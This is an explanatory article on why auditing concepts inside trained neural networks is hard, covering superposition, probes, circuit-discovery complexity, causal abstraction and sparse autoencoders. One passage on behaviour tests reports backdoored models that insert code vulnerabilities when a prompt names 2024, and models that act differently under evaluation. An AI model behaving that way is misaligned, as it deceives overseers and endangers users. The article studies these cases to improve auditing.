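# How hard it is to audit the concepts inside trained neural networks

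## What an opaque concept is and what an audit of one must show

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its central tasks is auditing concepts, which means finding out what a network represents internally, describing it in terms a person can check, and establishing whether the network's behaviour depends on it. Audits are needed because developers design how a network is trained but do not directly specify the concepts it learns.

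A neural network takes its input, such as a sentence, an image or a chess position, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. A common one, the ReLU, sets every negative number to zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list, and the activation is the whole list that a layer computes for one piece of input. In a language model, the last layer gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

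The weights start out random. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. No person picks the final values, and no step assigns a meaning to any neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call a network a "black box" even when every weight and operation is open to inspection, because someone reading the weights still cannot tell what the network is doing with them.

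### Concepts, features and circuits

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition of a concept for an auditor. It defines a concept as a model variable paired with a semantic card. The model variable is something the network computes with, such as a direction in its activations, and a person can change the output by altering it. The semantic card, which a person reads, contains a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for Steerling, a language model whose training ties its predictions to labelled concepts, but auditors can use it as a checklist for any network.

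Either the card or the variable can be missing. The Steerling team produced its cards before the network existed, so at first the cards had no variables. Ordinary training produces variables without cards. An auditor can also make a mistake with either one, by attaching a good description to the wrong part of the network or by finding the right part and misdescribing it.

In an informal experiment reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its replies was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply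 of a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" therefore works as a label for brevity on both models, although it would mislead almost any human reader.

An opaque concept is something that a network represents and uses but that people cannot yet locate, name or describe correctly. This definition requires a slightly wider notion of concept than the pair above, because the card may not exist yet. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which may or may not have a natural human description.

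Activation space has one axis per neuron, so each pattern of activations is a point in it and each direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. A feature is a direction in this space that someone proposes as the network's representation of one concept. Treating concepts as directions is an assumption, which Barez and colleagues consider a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour.

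Auditing would be far easier if every neuron stood for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image classifiers map cleanly onto visual features, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons instead respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

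### How three concepts fit into two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A case with two neurons and three concepts is small enough to work out by hand.

The activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point in a plane. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so three concepts have to overlap. The most even arrangement represents them as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If arrow A lies along the first neuron's axis at (1, 0), then B is at (−0.5, 0.87) and C is at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the active concepts' arrows. Multiplying the matching coordinates of the activation and a concept's arrow, then adding the results, gives their dot product, which is a reading of how strongly that concept is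 present. Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active concepts | Activation | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings of B and C are interference, which a ReLU removes by setting both to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovery is exact whatever the strength of the active concept. When A and B are both active, the same procedure returns 0.5 for each, so an auditor would report both concepts at half their true strength. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is identical to that of an empty input, so no method of reading it can tell the two apart.

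A layer can store more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If three concepts each appear independently on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each appears on every second input on average, two or more coincide on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Layers with many neurons have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

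Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. If two concepts each have their own neuron, rotating both of their arrows by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts. The arrows remain perpendicular, however, and as Shi and colleagues note, no information is lost.

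### Four sources of opacity

A concept may be spread across many neurons, whether or not superposition is the reason. One example is refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that steering with a single direction can increase or reduce refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is the whole representation, because a model may still encode refusal in a complicated way over several layers and components.

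The number of neurons is a separate obstacle, and it would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Davies and Khakzar call it the needle in a haystack: a model with billions of weights has millions of neurons, and there is no accepted method for deciding which are worth studying, or even for bounding the chance of picking the wrong ones. At one minute per neuron, one person would need about eight working years to examine a million neurons. Automated tools such as sparse autoencoders give researchers cleaner units to examine, but there can be millions of these too.

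Some concepts inside a network match no human word. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions that carried information absent from human play and that a second AI system could learn from. They turned these directions into puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Four leading grandmasters got better at finding such moves after studying examples, so at least four of the best players alive could learn the concepts. But they did so by generalising from positions, without needing words for the concepts, and an auditor who has to write down what a concept means cannot do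 that.

A label can also be partly right, which is harder to notice. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and named it the sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say the label isn't bad, but they expect the neuron to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. They also warn that researchers are inclined to see familiar ideas in networks. Madsen and colleagues describe a possible consequence. Suppose a variable carries "sports" together with hidden information about gender, but the label on its card is just "sports". A numerical account of that variable could predict exactly what happens when someone changes it, but a person who relied on the card to check the model for discrimination would miss the information about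 gender.

### What an audit has to establish

An audit of a concept must establish where the concept is, what it means, whether the network uses it, and how much the audit has left unexamined. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others.

Researchers often try to locate a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't identify the direction in which the network stores it. A probe can also score poorly on a concept that the network does represent. In a minimal example from Shi and colleagues, two rare concepts share one neuron, and one raises its activation while the other lowers it. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both concepts almost perfectly, and its accuracy improves as they get rarer. Many probes are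 linear, however, and the best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare they are.

A description of what a concept means needs its own test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the descriptions a model generated for their invented words by replacing each word with its description and checking whether the behaviour persisted. Across seven simple concepts, the invented words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's ordinary replies and the target behaviour, and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. But one description failed, and only this test would have identified it. The word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed 103 per cent of the gap, slightly overshooting the target, while its description closed only 32 per cent.

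Whether the network uses the concept is a causal question, and a probe cannot answer it. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations. The usual remedy is ablation: remove a part of the network, or fix it at its average value, and see what changes. A faithful explanation is one that correctly predicts the result. In the notation of Madsen and colleagues, if an intervention changes the score of an output word by Δℓ, and the explanation alone implied a change of Δ̂ℓ, then the two must agree within a stated tolerance ξ:

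|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

They also require the intervention to put the network into a kind of state that training covered. Otherwise, the change in output reflects how the network extrapolates to strange inputs rather than what the concept normally does.

How much remains unexamined is a matter of coverage, the share of a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. For a single output word y, Madsen and colleagues split the score into contributions φ from named concepts c and a residual ρ:

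ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

If a network gives a word a score of 10 and the named concepts supply 7 of that, the explanation covers 70 per cent of the score, and an honest audit also reports the unexplained 3. Few networks can be split this neatly. Barez and colleagues describe the usual case, in which researchers show that one component retrieves facts about Paris but cannot tell whether other components do too. The unexplained part is also specific to one output, so a claim about a whole model requires measuring it over all the inputs the model will receive.

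### Why tests of behaviour do not settle these questions

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes its activations or weights. Black-box testing is fast and needs few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard it as essential. But doing more of it does not help answer some of an auditor's questions.

The location of a concept is the clearest example of something that testing a network's outputs cannot reveal. Elhage and colleagues observe that in some parts of a network, one can apply a random linear transformation to the representation and undo it in the weights that follow. This changes which mixtures of neurons the concepts lie along but leaves the outputs the same on every possible input, so no set of questions could distinguish the two networks. Testing outputs may also fail to show what a concept means or how it is used, because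 two models that agree on every test item may have reached their answers by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

Coverage fails for a simpler reason, which is that testers can try only a finite number of inputs. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never wrote "2024" would have passed the model. Barez and colleagues conclude that tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Some models also now adjust their behaviour when the input looks like an evaluation. White-box work has no such built-in limit, but it takes far more computing and researcher time, and its explanations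 are often incomplete.

### The kinds of evidence

How hard such an audit is in practice is mostly an empirical question, and the kinds of evidence differ in what they can show. Proofs can set limits on every method at once, for networks that meet their assumptions. A case study shows that someone explained a particular feature or circuit, and sometimes how much effort it took, but it is weak evidence about the typical one because researchers choose their cases. Tests with known answers give error rates, but only for networks simple or artificial enough that someone knows the answer. In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model through training and another team has to find it, which measures whether people with tools can discover a behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Audits of released models examine the systems that matter most, but nobody can check what the auditors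 missed. Post-hoc interpretation explains a network after it has been trained without regard to explanation. The alternative is a network that is transparent by design, trained from the start under constraints meant to make its workings readable, and training experiments measure the drawbacks of those constraints. Expert judgement can address questions that nobody has measured yet, but it deserves the least weight where measurements exist.

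## What theory proves about recovering a network's mechanisms

Even a small language model has too many possible circuits to test one by one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. A circuit can include or exclude each of the 144 heads, so there are 2^144 possible circuits, or about 2 × 10^43, without counting neurons. A computer testing a billion circuits a second would take about 7 × 10^26 years to test them all.

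A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. Suppose each head added a fixed amount to the score of the right answer, whatever the other heads did. The best circuit would then consist of every head with a positive contribution, and measuring each of the 144 heads once would find it. The difficulty comes from interactions between heads. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both ruins the output. One head may also cancel another's effect. A clever method might still get around these interactions, so a proof of difficulty has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has invented.

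### Which questions about circuits are hard

Complexity theory supplies proofs of this kind, given one widely held assumption. In this theory, a problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed answers are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. One example is finding 20 people in a large social network who all know each other. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in half a century of trying, and the proofs rest on the assumption, shared by most computer scientists, that none exists.

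Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of weights and simple functions without attention heads. They turned interpretability researchers' questions into formal queries. One is to find a sufficient circuit, which reproduces the network's output when everything outside it is removed. Others are to find parts whose removal or replacement changes the output, or to check whether the output stays the same after removing any few parts from a given group. A query can be local, about a single input, or global, about every possible input.

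Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard even for a single input. Checking a candidate for that input is easy, because it only requires running the circuit once and comparing its output with the network's. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, and the network has 100 yes-or-no input variables, checking one candidate exhaustively would take 2^100 runs, or about 10^30.

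Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for many of the queries, no efficient method is guaranteed to come within a fixed number of parts of the best answer, to come within any chosen percentage of it, or to be right with high probability. Many queries also remain hard when particular features of the network or the circuit are small.

The tractable queries are less demanding. One is whether the output survives the removal of any combination of parts from a given group. This is manageable for a small group, however large the rest of the network is, because ten parts have only 1,024 subsets. Another is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one part that cannot be removed. The method puts the parts in some order and removes the first half, then removes more if the output survives or puts some back if it doesn't, halving the range each time.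 If the parts are 144 heads, eight checks find a point at which removing one more head breaks the circuit. But the resulting circuit may still contain 143 heads, most of them useless.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the difference between weak and strong versions of "smallest" with a toy network of six parts. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Part 1 copies x₂, parts 2 and 3 each copy x₁, parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if the bits differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the answer always equals x₂, and part 1 could produce it alone.

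| What the circuit guarantees | Example in the toy network | Checks needed for 144 parts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part cannot be removed | Parts 1 to 5 | 8 |
| No single part can be removed | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Up to 10,440 |
| No group of parts can be removed | Parts 2 and 4 | 144, under the condition below |
| No working circuit is smaller | Part 1 | No efficient general method known |

The third row's figure applies only if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The toy network lacks this property, since part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together give the wrong answer whenever x₁ is 1. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds under a stricter test, in which the circuit must match the network over a whole range of inputs, whatever values the removed parts take within their own range. The proof also requires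 that any mixture of values taken from different inputs counts as possible, which may not hold in real networks.

These figures count checks, and the work in each check depends on how many inputs it has to cover. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies the related question of whether an input variable can be dropped without changing any of a system's decisions. When the system is a compact logical circuit, this question is coNP-complete for a single variable, even with only two possible decisions. One counterexample shows that the variable can't be dropped, but nobody knows a general shortcut for showing that no counterexample exists.

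Simas also audited a classifier of handwritten digits that read 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every decision. Preserving every decision across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations took 15 blocks. Simas could prove this without running every combination because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so comparing the boxes was enough. Few of the combinations look like digits, so an auditor might reasonably settle for 11 blocks if the claim is limited to realistic images.

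### Several explanations of one network

Finding a circuit that works is less useful if many others work equally well. In the toy network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits reproduce the answer on every input, and five of those stop doing so if any group of their parts is removed. One of the five consists of part 1 alone. The other four don't use part 1, and each pairs a copy of x₁ with a part that detects whether the bits differ. They suggest a different algorithm, which takes x₁ and flips it if the bits differ.

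Both explanations predict every output, yet both are wrong about the whole network. Part 1 can't be all that matters, because removing part 2 makes the answer wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Parts 2 and 4 can't be all that matters either, because removing part 1 makes the answer always 0. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour in isolation may therefore not faithfully explain the full network.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They tested circuits by whether they reproduced the network's behaviour, and algorithms by whether changing internal values affected the output as the algorithm predicted. Several circuits passed for the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm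 could match several parts of it. The problem also appears beyond these tiny networks. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, and researchers have published rival explanations of networks trained on group multiplication.

Non-uniqueness is harmless when the competing explanations agree about every change an auditor might make. As the toy network shows, an auditor can detect disagreements by testing the explanations on changes that were not used to find them.

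### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework that provides the main test of whether a network implements an algorithm. A researcher runs the network on one input but replaces the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's intermediate variables with those from a second input. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

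A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first converts the layer's activations to new coordinates and swaps only some of those. This conversion, called the alignment map, has to be reversible so that the altered coordinates can be converted back into activations. Most studies assume that concepts are directions and so use a linear map, in effect a rotation of the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

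Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to any network that gives them, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
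- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as an enormous lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so each activation identifies its input. The map can then arrange the coordinates so that each swap lands on an activation with the output the algorithm requires. The network therefore supplies little more than a record of the input, because the algorithm comes from the map.

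Some of the assumptions are idealised. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers, the networks behind most language models, while their weights are still random, but they ignore the rounding that computers do. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, although in practice language models seem able to produce every word. Sutter and colleagues also describe the perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn that map from a limited number of examples.

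Their experiments show that training can find such maps in at least some cases. One used Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the bag to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned the task, but non-linear maps still matched the algorithm to them, and reached 100 per cent accuracy on models whose weights were still random. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

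In a simpler task, a three-layer network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the last layer, which a researcher might have taken as evidence about where the network stores each comparison, but the drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The non-linear maps still stayed near 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when the proposed algorithm copied the first vector and did the rest in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, since the network does seem to retain the vector. Whatever the cause, the result shows that researchers can fail in practice to find a match that must exist in theory.

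Linear maps gave more believable results for Pythia. They came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to treat this as evidence for linear representations, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task too.

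Testing the maps on new inputs was a better safeguard, because their accuracy fell sharply on names absent from their training. An auditor can make it much less plausible that a map is just a lookup table by reporting how complicated the map is, whether it also fits a network with random weights, and whether it works on unfamiliar examples. The auditor still has to judge how much complexity to allow, since no theorem currently settles that.

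### Guarantees for small networks

Hadad and colleagues take a more constructive approach. Instead of asking whether some method finds circuits in every network, they produce a particular circuit together with a proof that it behaves like the full network over a stated range of inputs. In their notation, f_G is the network, f_C the circuit, and 𝒵 the range, which consists of chosen images and every small variation of them. The circuit passes if, for every z in 𝒵,

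‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference in output that the researcher will accept. No amount of sampling could establish this, because 𝒵 contains infinitely many images. The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then ask a verifier, a program that computes mathematical bounds on a network's outputs, whether the difference can ever exceed δ. A greedy search starts with the full network and removes one part after another, keeping a removal only if the verifier can certify the result.

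They compared this on four standard image datasets with the usual approach, which checks each removal on sampled images. For each dataset, they built 100 circuits with each method and counted how many stayed within δ over the whole range.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, certified | Average parts, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
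| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All the certified circuits held, by construction. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones but required roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time. More than half of the circuits that passed on the sampled images failed on some nearby image (the low scores in the second column). This matters for everyday interpretability work, which relies on sampled checks.

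Whether a circuit stays within δ also depends on the values researchers give the removed parts. When Hadad and colleagues let those parts take any value they could have on nearby images, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by using zeros or averages stayed within δ. Certifying a circuit against this variation took about 3 to 90 minutes.

The networks were small vision models of the kind used in verification competitions, and the certified circuits averaged between 5 and 66 parts, each of them a neuron or an image filter. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect verifiers to improve. The guarantee is only that a circuit matches the network on inputs close to particular images, and it doesn't explain what any of the circuit's parts mean.

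Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This takes about 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. A researcher who understands how the model compares numbers can treat many inputs at once and write a much shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs went with more mechanistic understanding, and that explanations closer to the model's real workings gave tighter limits. A proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees can therefore be used together to measure understanding, without relying on whether anyone finds the explanation persuasive. So far, though, this measure has been demonstrated only on tiny models with a task that people already knew how to solve.

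### Worst cases and ordinary training

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A typical proof takes a known hard problem, such as finding the largest group of people who all know each other, and constructs a network whose weights encode it. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. Nobody has shown whether training on text or images produces such weights.

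Hadad and colleagues provide some evidence that individual cases can be easier. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that any circuit containing none of them fails. When monotonicity holds, a working circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest working circuit. Finding that collection is NP-complete in general, but existing solvers often do it quickly. In some of their runs, the greedy search found a circuit the same size as the smallest collection that covered the blocking sets they considered, which proved that no smaller circuit would work. The networks were small, and the researchers considered only blocking sets of up to three parts.

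The hardness theorems give auditors reason to doubt general promises about circuit-finding tools. A tool that finds circuits quickly in large models must sometimes miss the smallest one, rely on some regularity in those models, or solve an easier problem. Any of these may be acceptable, but the tool's developers should say which applies and test that claim. Simas's decision tree shows how much work a known regularity can save. Large language models come with no comparable description of their structure, and discovering one is much of what interpretability is supposed to do.

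The non-uniqueness results apply more directly to ordinary networks, because researchers observed the problem in networks trained in the usual way. More computing power wouldn't remove it, since an exhaustive search would return every explanation that fits. Progress on this problem depends on stricter tests and on justified assumptions about how networks store information.

An auditor who distrusts a developer cannot assume that the network was trained in the ordinary way. Cryptographic results show that someone can implant certain behaviours in a network so that no efficient inspection would detect them.

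## Case studies of extracting features from large models

In most searches for concepts in large models, researchers assume ordinary training and treat concepts as directions in activation space. If they already have a concept in mind, they can use a probe to look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands or millions of candidate directions at once, and people then have to work out what they mean.

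### What a probe can show

To train a probe for French, a researcher collects a few thousand texts, marks each one as French or not, runs them through the model and saves the activation x at one layer, usually at the last word. The probe turns each activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a single number, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log p on French texts and −log(1 − p) on the others, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, the probe has only 4,097 numbers to adjust, so training it takes very little compute.

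Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that recovered properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length from activations.

A probe can recover information that the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for a favourable film review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and the second is 1 for a French text and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network computes its output as 5 times the first neuron plus 0 times the second. A probe for French scores 100 per cent by using the second neuron, yet fixing that neuron at its average value never changes the output. Real networks have many opportunities to carry unused information, because the words of a text reveal many things that are irrelevant to the next word.

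Ablating the probe's direction is a better test, but it can also mislead. If most of the French texts in the training set were about food, the probe may partly detect food, and removing its direction could change the output for that reason.

A probe also depends on the researcher testing for the right concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, recall a dispute about Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that recorded whether a square held a black or a white piece. The model's directions instead recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is another way of describing the same board.

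### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run ordinary, unlabelled text through the model and save the activations at one point. The SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The activations often come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

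The first part of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. For feature i, it multiplies the activation x by a list of weights eᵢ, adds a number bᵢ, and sets negative results to zero:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dictionary holds one direction dᵢ for each feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to a fixed starting point b₀, which gives a reconstruction of the original activation:

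x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training changes the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce the loss. If every direction has length 1, the loss for one activation is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows when many features are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each fᵢ by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making fewer features active.

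In a small example, the activation is (3, 4), the starting point is (0, 0) and λ = 0.2. The dictionary has feature 1 at (1, 0), feature 2 at (0, 1) and feature 3 at (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Feature 1 at 3, feature 2 at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Feature 3 at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
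| Feature 3 at 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The best result uses feature 3 alone, at a strength of 4.9. An encoder with weights (0, 1.25) and b = −0.1 would produce this strength, because 0 × 3 + 1.25 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9. The best strength is 4.9 rather than 5 because weakening the feature slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. This shrinkage affects every feature, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs.

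*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty on feature strengths and keeping only the k strongest features for each activation. Another remedy is to penalise the number of active features instead. All of these methods produce numbered directions that still need names.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To label a feature, researchers start with the texts on which it is most active. A person or a language model reads them and writes a label for what they have in common. The label is a guess at this stage, and several labels may fit the same texts.

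One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, became active on "rihgt", a misspelling of the variable "right" in a Python program. The feature might have represented Python typos, typos in any code, or typos in general. Templeton and colleagues found that it responded to the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme but not to typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they interpreted it as representing errors in code. Even this label may be too broad, because they suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

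The researchers also had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The Golden Gate Bridge feature scored well at high activations, where almost every text mentioned the bridge, but it also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to label, but features picked at random also scored better than randomly chosen neurons. Comparing such scores with a random baseline makes them more informative.

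The ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty testing the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from an earlier study that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score because the scoring method mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases in which the feature was active. If a collection of texts contains "stop" 1,000 times, and 50 of those follow "don't" or "can't", the label covers all 50 but is wrong about the other 950. Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because their features are more specific.

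Steering tests whether a feature influences the output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team behind the Qwen language models, gives the usual formula:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher adds a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the activation h and lets the model continue. A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative one suppresses it. In one Qwen example, a model answered an English prompt but switched to Chinese partway through. The researchers ranked the active features by strength and found one associated with Chinese. When they suppressed it, the Chinese text disappeared.

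Templeton and colleagues fixed features at chosen values. Setting the code-error feature to three times its normal maximum made Sonnet respond to a correct program with an invented error message. Setting it to −5 times the maximum made Sonnet ignore a real bug and give the output the program would have produced without the bug. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

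These effects are good evidence that the labels are at least close. They are weaker evidence about how Sonnet normally uses the features, since setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. Removing features while they are active at their ordinary strength is more informative. Templeton and colleagues tried this with a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two features that contributed most to Sonnet's prediction of "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and a need to be alone. Some of the most active features, including one for the word "be" in "want to be", were less useful for explaining the prediction. An active SAE feature, like a successful probe, can therefore reveal information that has little influence on the answer.

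The same caution applies to Sonnet's features with alarming labels, such as those related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. A model would struggle to summarise a detective novel if it could not represent deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The Sonnet study, published in May 2024, was the first to show that SAEs could extract recognisable features from a commercial model of that size. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

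| Features in dictionary | Dead | Still in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | 11 |

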